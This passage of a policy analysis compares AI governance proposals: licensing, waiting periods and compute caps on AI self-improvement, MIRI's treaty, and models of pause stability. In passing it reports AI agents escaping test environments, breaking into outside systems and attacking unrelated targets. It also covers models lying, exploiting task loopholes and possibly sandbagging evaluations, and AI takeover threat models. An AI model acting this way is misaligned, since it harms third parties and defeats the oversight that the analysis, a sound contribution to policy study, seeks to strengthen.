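Regulators could review only important changes. The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses the term "substantial modification" for a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights, that calls for a new risk assessment. The new Commerce Department official would write more detailed criteria.

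Small updates can add up. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a weekly update improves them by only about 4.5 percent, which doesn't look substantial, but after sixteen weeks they have doubled. The regulator could measure the total change since the last approved version instead of assessing each update separately. With a limit of 25 percent, the developer would need a new review every five weeks, and each review would take 30 of those 35 days.

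At that point, it may be more practical to license the developer's testing process and inspect it continuously. Aviation has a partial precedent. Mark and Scher explain that one certificate approves an aircraft's design and another allows a company to manufacture copies. But those copies are supposed to be identical, whereas a weekly update is meant to change the model. A licence for the process would also rely heavily on the company's own tests.

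### Danger before release

An unreleased AI model can still cause harm, whereas a drug that fails to reach the market is mostly harmless because patients don't take it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that thieves could steal the model, and its developer can also use it internally. Mascellino describes four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. These happened during testing, so a licensing law that requires more tests for dangerous capabilities also needs rules for running them safely.

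Licensing only the public release could make progress less visible. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and waits six months for approval while its staff use the model for research. At the fastest rate in the earlier table, the company's best internal model in July would have about three times the time horizon of the one it was allowed to sell. A company might also sell only its weaker models and keep the strongest ones for itself.

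Governments could require approval earlier, before training begins, but there would be no model to test, so a regulator could examine only the developer's plans, forecasts and security. Mark and Scher favour making developers present a safety case at this stage. That could stop a careless company, but the regulator would lack much of the evidence that makes drug approval work.

Requiring approval before internal use would at least give testers a model to examine, and the advocacy groups asked for tests at that point in their letter to the Senate. The July version of the FRONTIER Act takes a weaker approach, requiring large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms in its summary that emergency orders could cover internal use. But developers often use unfinished models to help with research, so it would be hard to define when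 internal use begins. If those models are speeding up the development of their successors, each review would also slow that research.

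## Self-accelerating progress: legal speed limits

Supporters of speed limits want to slow laboratories' own research, which under licensing would be an unwanted side effect of review. They argue that takeoff speed depends partly on what companies do with their newest models, so a law that changes how companies use them can slow takeoff and lengthen warning time.

A legal speed limit restricts how soon a new model may work on its successors, how much computation a company may spend on that work, or how fast capabilities may rise. The limit has to apply inside the company, because staff can use a new model to build the next one even if it is kept from customers.

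Some of the demand for pacing AI development comes from within the industry. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, came after the letter.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

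In September 2026, three months after proposing mandatory tests for frontier models, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies also had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

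A delay is useful only if people learn something from it. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. Studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the behaviour that worries researchers. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

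His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. These evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. There is a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

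*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details of several. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they started training it and again when they started using it internally. Outside testing would work much as in Amodei's June proposal, but the government could use a set procedure to block training and internal use as well as public release.

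Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. Amodei asks for much more in his essay than Anthropic did in the draft bill it circulated in October.

### A waiting period for new models

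Amodei describes self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, a model might build its successor, which would build another, without any person intervening or understanding the process. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this, and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it.

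He proposes a legal waiting period between the two extremes. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and the wait is 60 days. Until 30 April, the company could test the model and might also sell it, but the researchers developing the next one would have to use an older model. The AI Futures Project sees this order as an advantage because the public would encounter a new model before it began to speed up AI research, which would give society more time to respond. Licensing only the public release can let a model speed up research before the public encounters it.

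A fixed waiting period also has more effect when AI is improving quickly. The table compares the newest model's time horizon with that of the best model allowed to work on research, assuming the company improves its models steadily. The AI Futures Project suggested the nine-month wait, and the monthly doubling represents a much faster takeoff than METR has measured.

| Waiting period | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
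|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.03 times | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 60 days | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |
| 90 days | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 9 months | 1.7 times | 5.7 times | 512 times |

The largest gaps could not last in practice, because a company whose research models were hundreds of times weaker than its newest model would make slower progress, and the gap would shrink. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. People who doubt that AI will accelerate may find such a rule easier to accept than a pause, because if their forecast is right, it would burden companies very little.

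Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to improve the capabilities of later ones. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model (the first and usually the largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then.

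Amodei said the delay had allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number means little unless we know how serious the issues were, but moving the staff was probably a real sacrifice, because Anthropic had just become a publicly traded company and investors want it to keep up with its competitors.

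OpenAI also acknowledged the problem in its June blueprint, which reported early signs of recursive self-improvement and predicted that it would increase competitive pressure between companies and between nations. By December, Mowshowitz was writing that OpenAI "also wants to pace". Competitive pressure is a good argument for legislation, because a company that waits 90 days on its own could fall behind one that does not wait, whereas a law could impose the same wait on both.

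### Bills in Washington and Sacramento

On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill they were still writing. The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and let outsiders check their work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The government could fine companies that broke the rules and would have emergency powers over dangerous models. States could adopt stronger protections. Maloy said companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

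The bill's 18-month delay would be a particular problem for any limit on pace, because the limit could not undo progress made before it took effect. Delay matters less for a disclosure rule, which can still reveal what a company is currently doing. If AI research is accelerating, the months before the law takes effect may also be when slowing it would be least disruptive, because companies and their customers do not yet depend on the stronger models.

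On 7 December, California State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would regulate self-improvement directly. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest AI companies may spend on self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

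Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them. Each would publish a monthly report on how much computing power it used for safety and how much for improving capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the figures. Becker's office was still working out what the evaluations would cost. Bonta connected the bill to his lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI had since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks.

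A second Focal News article, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes the limits differently. According to it, the emergency services office could impose them only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then also require companies to devote a percentage of their computing power to reducing risks. The article also mentions a separate bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that would temporarily pause self-improvement.

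A cap that applies from the start does not depend on anyone noticing the danger. A conditional cap imposes no burden if progress stays slow, but officials have to recognise the acceleration and defend their finding while it continues. Monthly reports would help them. At METR's estimated rate, time horizons grow by about 21 percent in a month and almost 80 percent in a quarter, so an office that adjusts its limits quarterly would need to anticipate a lot of progress.

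The bill also has to become law, and at SB 53's pace it would take effect around the end of 2027. By then, time horizons would have grown about tenfold at the rate METR estimates. A federal law like the draft Great American AI Act could override the bill, though the SAFE AI Act's sponsors want to let states go further.

### What a speed limit could measure

A law that limits pace needs a quantity that inspectors can check and companies cannot easily manipulate. Four candidates recur in the proposals.

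| Quantity | How inspectors could measure it | How a company could get around the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Training dates and records of each model's use | Postpone declaring a model finished |
| Share of compute | Data-centre records | Describe research on capabilities as safety work |
| Measured capability | Tests of internal models | Train a model to do badly on the tests |
| Degree of automation | Records of who wrote code and ran experiments | Have staff approve AI's work without examining it |

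Dates are simple to check, but a waiting period also depends on two judgements. The first is whether a model has "significantly greater" capabilities. As with licensing, the regulator would have to add up small updates so that companies could not use a series of them to avoid the rule. The second is whether a particular use of a model counts as research to improve capabilities. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could decide this with some practice. Ideally, the project would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

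Limiting the share of computing power that companies can spend on improving capabilities makes it unnecessary for regulators to inspect every use. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on running models for outside customers, which would let them keep earning revenue, and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent for improving capabilities. To stop companies from passing off other work as safety research, the law would require them to publish the results and most of the code from that research. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve capabilities would pay for all of the work, while its competitors would benefit from what it published.

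Publication could make safety experiments less useful, because companies may keep their best methods out of them to avoid revealing those methods. Companies could also pay an outside firm to generate training data and count that firm's computing power as service to a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. It thinks embedded auditors would be the best way to enforce this, though whistleblower protections and severe penalties might be enough.

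A cap set as a fixed share of computing power also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. Suppose a company spends half its computing power on improving capabilities and a law reduces this to 5 percent, a tenfold cut. If the company's total computing power triples every year, the 5 percent will match the original amount in a little over two years. Better algorithms would shorten that time. California's quarterly reviews could correct for this growth if officials were willing to tighten the cap each time.

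Limiting measured capability comes closer to what governments care about. A regulator could combine many tests into an index and cap how much it could rise each year, keeping some tests private so that companies could not prepare for them. If a company trained its model to hide abilities, auditors could train the model further on the tested tasks and see whether its score jumped. But developers cannot predict a model's abilities exactly, so a training run could exceed the limit unintentionally. The regulator could then restrict the model's use, but someone could still steal it.

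The degree of automation is the most direct measure of self-improvement and probably the hardest to define. In August, ARI (2026) proposed that companies file confidential quarterly reports on automated AI research, using figures that auditors could check, and report important changes within four business days. Small errors in these figures could matter, since automating the last few tasks may bring most of the acceleration.

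Requiring human oversight does not solve this measurement problem. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses an existing "red line" under which no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. An engineer who approves 500 code changes a day formally provides human approval but probably understands few of the changes. The paper recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over the work. This standard is better, but an inspector would find it harder to verify than a signed approval.

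Limits on these quantities also slow progress at different times. Limits on compute share gain most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak, whereas a waiting period slows progress more when AI is more capable. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is more valuable later, when the dangers are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. However, if other countries can easily steal or copy models, slowing down early helps by leaving them less to take.

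Since pace is only a rough guide to danger, a law could limit risk directly instead. The AI Futures Project described a system in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and gave 1 percent a month as an example of a limit. In August it considered this the best eventual design but thought it would be hard to execute well. Lifland, a member of the group, now favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei is more hopeful about blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Regulators would then have to judge how safe each model is.

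Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* expresses doubt that policymakers can yet design good standards for frontier models, but acknowledges that the public must currently trust the laboratories to make the automation of AI research go well. The doubt about standards is a much stronger objection to a risk limit than to a waiting period, which needs only moderately skilled inspectors. A waiting period or compute cap that applies equally to every developer also gives officials less opportunity to punish a company they dislike.

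### Are the delays too short?

The mathematician Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic's 14 days might achieve little. If six more generations of Claude models come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, waiting 14 days for each adds up to 84 days. Häggström compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

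Even 84 days may be an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that research stops during each wait, when the company would actually continue it with its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026) account for this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their figure for 60-day waits, 126 days, is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The pretraining delay probably matters even less, since Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime.

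A short wait can still be useful practice. Anthropic and its evaluators will have to decide which uses of a model count as research on capabilities, and they can find mistakes in those decisions before a longer wait becomes necessary. Lifland supports the experiment partly for this reason, but recommends a wait longer than 60 to 90 days. A legislature could start with a 60-day wait and let an agency extend it, as Amodei suggests, but the law would achieve little unless the agency did extend it.

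Häggström also objects that Amodei supports longer waits but will not adopt them unless competitors do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Amodei's answer is a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He argues that this works better when that company is ahead, although being ahead also accelerates the field.

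Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's example draws other companies into the race towards superintelligence as well as the race to be safe. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei also concedes that the strategy partly works for a company that is not in the lead, which weakens the case for staying in the lead. This dispute is mainly about what Anthropic should do on its own. If a law imposed the same wait on every American developer, competition among them would no longer be a reason to keep the wait short.

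Some critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. When the company earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine. Embedded evaluators could partly address this doubt by checking whether Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait, but they could not make it adopt a longer one.

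### Rivals abroad

A national speed limit does not bind foreign companies. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and a law delays the Americans by six months. If Chinese companies continue at their old pace, the lead falls to three months. Someone who fears that an authoritarian government will build superintelligence first could reasonably consider this shorter lead more dangerous than an unrestrained American industry.

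The lead may shrink by less than this, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models. Some train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and they may steal algorithms or model files. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less valuable secrets to steal. If copying accounted for half of Chinese progress, the six-month American delay might delay Chinese developers by three months, leaving a lead of six months instead of three. Nobody knows the true fraction, and it could fall as Chinese companies do more of their own research.

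Amodei would also protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and supports three bills to do so. Mowshowitz agrees that the US can slow China in other ways and has room to take reasonable precautions. Export controls would make a domestic slowdown safer, but they may make Beijing less willing to agree to a joint one. Amodei proposes to pursue both export controls and a joint slowdown, and welcomes a hotline that Washington and Beijing have agreed on for reporting AI incidents. A joint slowdown would need much more than a hotline, because each government would have to verify that the other's laboratories had slowed down.

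How much international agreement matters depends on how long researchers need to reduce the risks. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and hopes to gain a year or two. Lifland expects that making the risk very low would take many years of slower progress. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international deal. Lifland would pause AI research now to show China that the US was serious, then try to negotiate. If that failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. If Lifland is right, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a useful start, but no purely domestic speed limit could provide enough time.

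## A possible sudden jump: bans in advance

A speed limit helps only if each new model is a modest improvement on the last. If a single training run could produce a far more capable model, a 60-day wait before using it might come too late, because a dangerous system would already exist. Supporters of bans in advance therefore want governments to forbid some kinds of development while AI is still too weak to cause a global disaster.

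### The case for stopping early

The best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats takeoff as a question of returns on investment, meaning how much further improvement becomes possible when an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself. If each improvement leads to another 90 percent as large, the gains shrink and approach a total of ten times the first one, but if each leads to another 110 percent as large, they keep growing. The two processes look much alike at first, and a small change in method could turn one into the other.

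Yudkowsky also points to human evolution, in which a fairly modest change in brains produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution was not selecting apes for technological skill. AI developers pursue whatever looks useful, so he argued that they are less likely to come upon such a large gain all at once.

Even gradual progress might not produce a warning that people agree on. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone in the building knows it is acceptable to leave. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no comparable signal would come before AGI, and that shortly before it arrived, experts would still disagree about how close it was.

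The argument also depends on the harm being permanent. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that humanity could probably survive AI-enabled wars, cyberattacks and economic crises. Their main fear is an AI system that permanently takes power from people and then kills them, deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing something else. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. A government could therefore accept their proposal without being nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

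On this view, tests cannot show in advance whether a powerful system is safe, because developers can safely test only systems too weak to take control, and stronger ones may behave differently. Scher and colleagues note that current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. They expect much harder problems to appear only once systems are so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

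### Which claims need a jump

Most of this argument would still apply if AI progress were continuous.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A law written after the warning sign would come too late | Fast growth |
| A single failure could be final | Irreversible harm, at any speed |
| Good behaviour in tests may not last | A first system that could take control, at any speed |
| Tests will not show when to stop | A jump, or abilities that the tests miss |
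| The limit has to be far below the dangerous level | A jump, or great uncertainty about where that level is |

The possibility of a sudden jump matters most for where a regulator sets the limit. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 100 on some index. If each new model scores at most 30 percent more than the last, a regulator can let models reach 76 and be confident that the next one will stay below 100. If a new model could score ten times as much as the last, the limit has to be below 10. Someone who expects fast but continuous growth could therefore support a ban but want it to begin much later, after tests show that models are approaching the dangerous level.

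Scher and colleagues justify low limits mainly by saying that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and they do not rely on a forecast of a jump. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model because afterwards governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which would need much more intrusive monitoring.

### MIRI's draft agreement

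The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers had made it safe to continue. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. MIRI wants every country to take part. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

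The limits on training depend on compute:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is below the compute used to train some models that existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at that scale. The parties could change the limits later.

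Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and give inspectors physical access to the data centres that hold them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are widely used AI chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed for low-precision arithmetic, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone using only these chips could secretly pass the lower limit but would find the upper one much harder to reach.

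The most controversial part is a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability threefold each year. At that rate, a training run just below the monitoring limit would match today's forbidden runs after a little over four years. A single discovery can also bring several years of improvement at once. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, may have cut the computation needed sevenfold, or about two years of ordinary progress.

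The agreement would allow specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses MIRI's agreement as its example, says governments might also forbid research that would undermine inspections, such as ways of training one model across many scattered groups of chips. It does not settle exactly which research should be forbidden. That may be hard to decide, since a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train might work equally well for a general one.

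If a country refused to comply, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its AI projects. The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems and experts agreed that their methods worked. MIRI admits that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this and suggests starting with transparency measures.

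### Building the pause button

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development before MIRI's draft did. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) focus on the system any such treaty would need, which they call a "Compute Pause Button".

Al Ramiah and colleagues would put some controls into the chips themselves. A chip could cap its computation at a set amount, run only approved models, connect only to a fixed group of other chips, or stop working unless an authority renewed its licence. A global register and identity checks on buyers would help track chips through the supply chain, while export controls and production quotas would limit how many reached the market. They think all of these controls have to work together, because a limit on each chip does little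 if nobody knows where the chips are.

They compare enforcement to taxation. A tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors later look for fraud. Similarly, a treaty would set the compute limit, chips would block most violations, and inspectors would check the records afterwards. Some of the hardware does not yet exist in a usable form, so governments would have to develop it before they could enforce the limit this way.

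Al Ramiah and colleagues chose compute, rather than tests for dangerous abilities, as the trigger because people can test only for dangers they have thought of. Their system would still use broad tests of ability to revise the compute threshold. If a new model matched the best older ones with less compute, the authority would lower the threshold.

### Two proposals in Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model. A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate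 death penalty".

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The permanent ban would therefore begin at AGI, well before superintelligence in the usual sense. A second definition covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. This is much closer to MIRI's concern, but it is harder to test for safely.

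The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Banning precursors makes sense if the final step could be sudden. But leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, so the ban, read literally, could cover models people use every day. The new department would need to specify how much deception is enough for the ban to apply.

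Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would take effect without one. Based on MIRI's estimate of how far China is behind, the United States might then have only about six months to reach a deal before its developers lost their lead.

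Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban a process instead of a level of ability. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary Khanna gave CNBC in September. It would bar models from recursively improving themselves, or changing their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement, until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would license both training and deployment, place independent auditors inside frontier laboratories, and regulate advanced chips. Employees who disabled a kill switch or containment system would face criminal penalties.

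Khanna's ban could prevent a sudden jump caused by recursive self-improvement. It would not cover a jump caused by a new algorithm that people discovered, though the licensing rules might still cover the resulting model. The ban's scope also depends heavily on how it defines self-improvement. A broad definition could cover GPT-5.3-Codex, which helped OpenAI's staff with its own development, while a narrow one might apply only when no person was involved.

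### How long a pause could hold

Rival governments will not keep to a pause unless each can catch the other cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how catching cheating in time becomes harder as the world's stock of chips grows.

In the model, one country leads and another is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. So if both countries agree to pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has 12 months to discover this and restart before the follower overtakes it.

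That time shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner.

Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while one caught in time returns to racing and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need to find violations faster to keep the same chance of catching them in time, so monitoring costs more. Neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5, since that is all it gains from pausing instead of racing.

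| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If computing power doubles every three months, cooperation lasts only 10.9 months. Takeoff speed has surprisingly little effect on how long cooperation lasts. Gan's main case assumes that it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Stretching this to 36 months extends cooperation only from 18.9 to 19.1 months.

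These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and no evidence supports particular values for them. The model also assumes that a leader who is overtaken, even temporarily, loses its strategic position. With Gan's numbers, the leader would still reach the end of takeoff first after a scheduled restart, so a government that cared only about finishing first would have less reason to fear being overtaken. Closer rivals would have less time to reach an agreement. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the standard monitoring cost.

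An agreement that freezes AI's abilities but lets the stock of chips grow becomes harder to enforce each month, and this general result is more useful than the dates. Gan finds that a verified commitment to equal safety research could extend cooperation to 25.5 months by making the pause more valuable. Production quotas like those in the "Pause Button" paper would limit the growth of the stock directly. MIRI's inspections would make it difficult to use the growing stock secretly, but a government could still leave the agreement openly and use its own chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying existing chips and chip factories might make such a breakout take a decade or more, but they chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using current AI.

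### Stored-up hardware

The same growth could make the end of a pause more dangerous than its beginning, so a ban meant to prevent a sudden jump could help cause one. If the stock of chips doubled every six months for three years, it would grow 64-fold and research speed would grow eightfold. Under Gan's equations, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months before the pause would then take about three and a half months.

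Governments could reduce this risk by limiting chip production, or by lifting the ban gradually and capping the share of compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train stronger models, though they would still want chips to serve customers. Gan leaves out this effect on investment.

A faster restart may also be safer if researchers have learned enough during the pause. In Gan's scenario, a three-year pause by both countries, with safety research continuing, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 2.3 percent despite the extra chips. But this assumes that the first country to finish takeoff also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the chance after a two-year pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent. The scenario also assumes that what researchers learn from weaker models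 protects people from stronger ones, which many supporters of a ban doubt.

### Hidden work and lost benefits

A ban could stop the companies that regulators can see and leave secret projects running. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but a few researchers can improve an algorithm with much less. The ban might also reduce warning time, since legal developers would no longer release models that showed everyone else what was possible. MIRI replies that delay makes secrecy easier, because chips keep spreading and governments may build hidden data centres. This is a good reason to start tracking chips soon, but it does not show that inspectors could find a small group working on theory.

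A long ban would also delay benefits such as new medicines, and some people would die before they arrived. MIRI accepts this because it thinks extinction would be far worse. Its agreement would preserve the benefits of current models, but researchers couldn't train models above the cap for alignment experiments. If Amodei is right that the most useful evidence comes from models strong enough to show dangerous behaviour, this could slow the alignment research that the ban is meant to allow time for. Some people hope to shorten the halt by having AI do alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first AI systems capable of helping might not be trustworthy, and that stronger ones would be riskier to build.

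Tracking chips and questioning researchers would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority and international oversight. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a controllable superintelligence could leave power with one to ten people. This argument matters most to someone who expects developers to control superintelligence, which MIRI thinks they are not on course to do.

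## Evidence on the speed of AI progress

Each proposal described so far depends on a belief about how AI will progress, and researchers can now test some of those beliefs. By December 2026, there was strong evidence that AI was improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers. There was also fairly good evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, though the best of it came from one company. There was little sign that AI's abilities had ever jumped.

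### The pace of progress

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. The best model of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks to the set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which is the source of METR's latest figures of 27 hours and a doubling every 3.6 months.

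The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual testers differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour estimate anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

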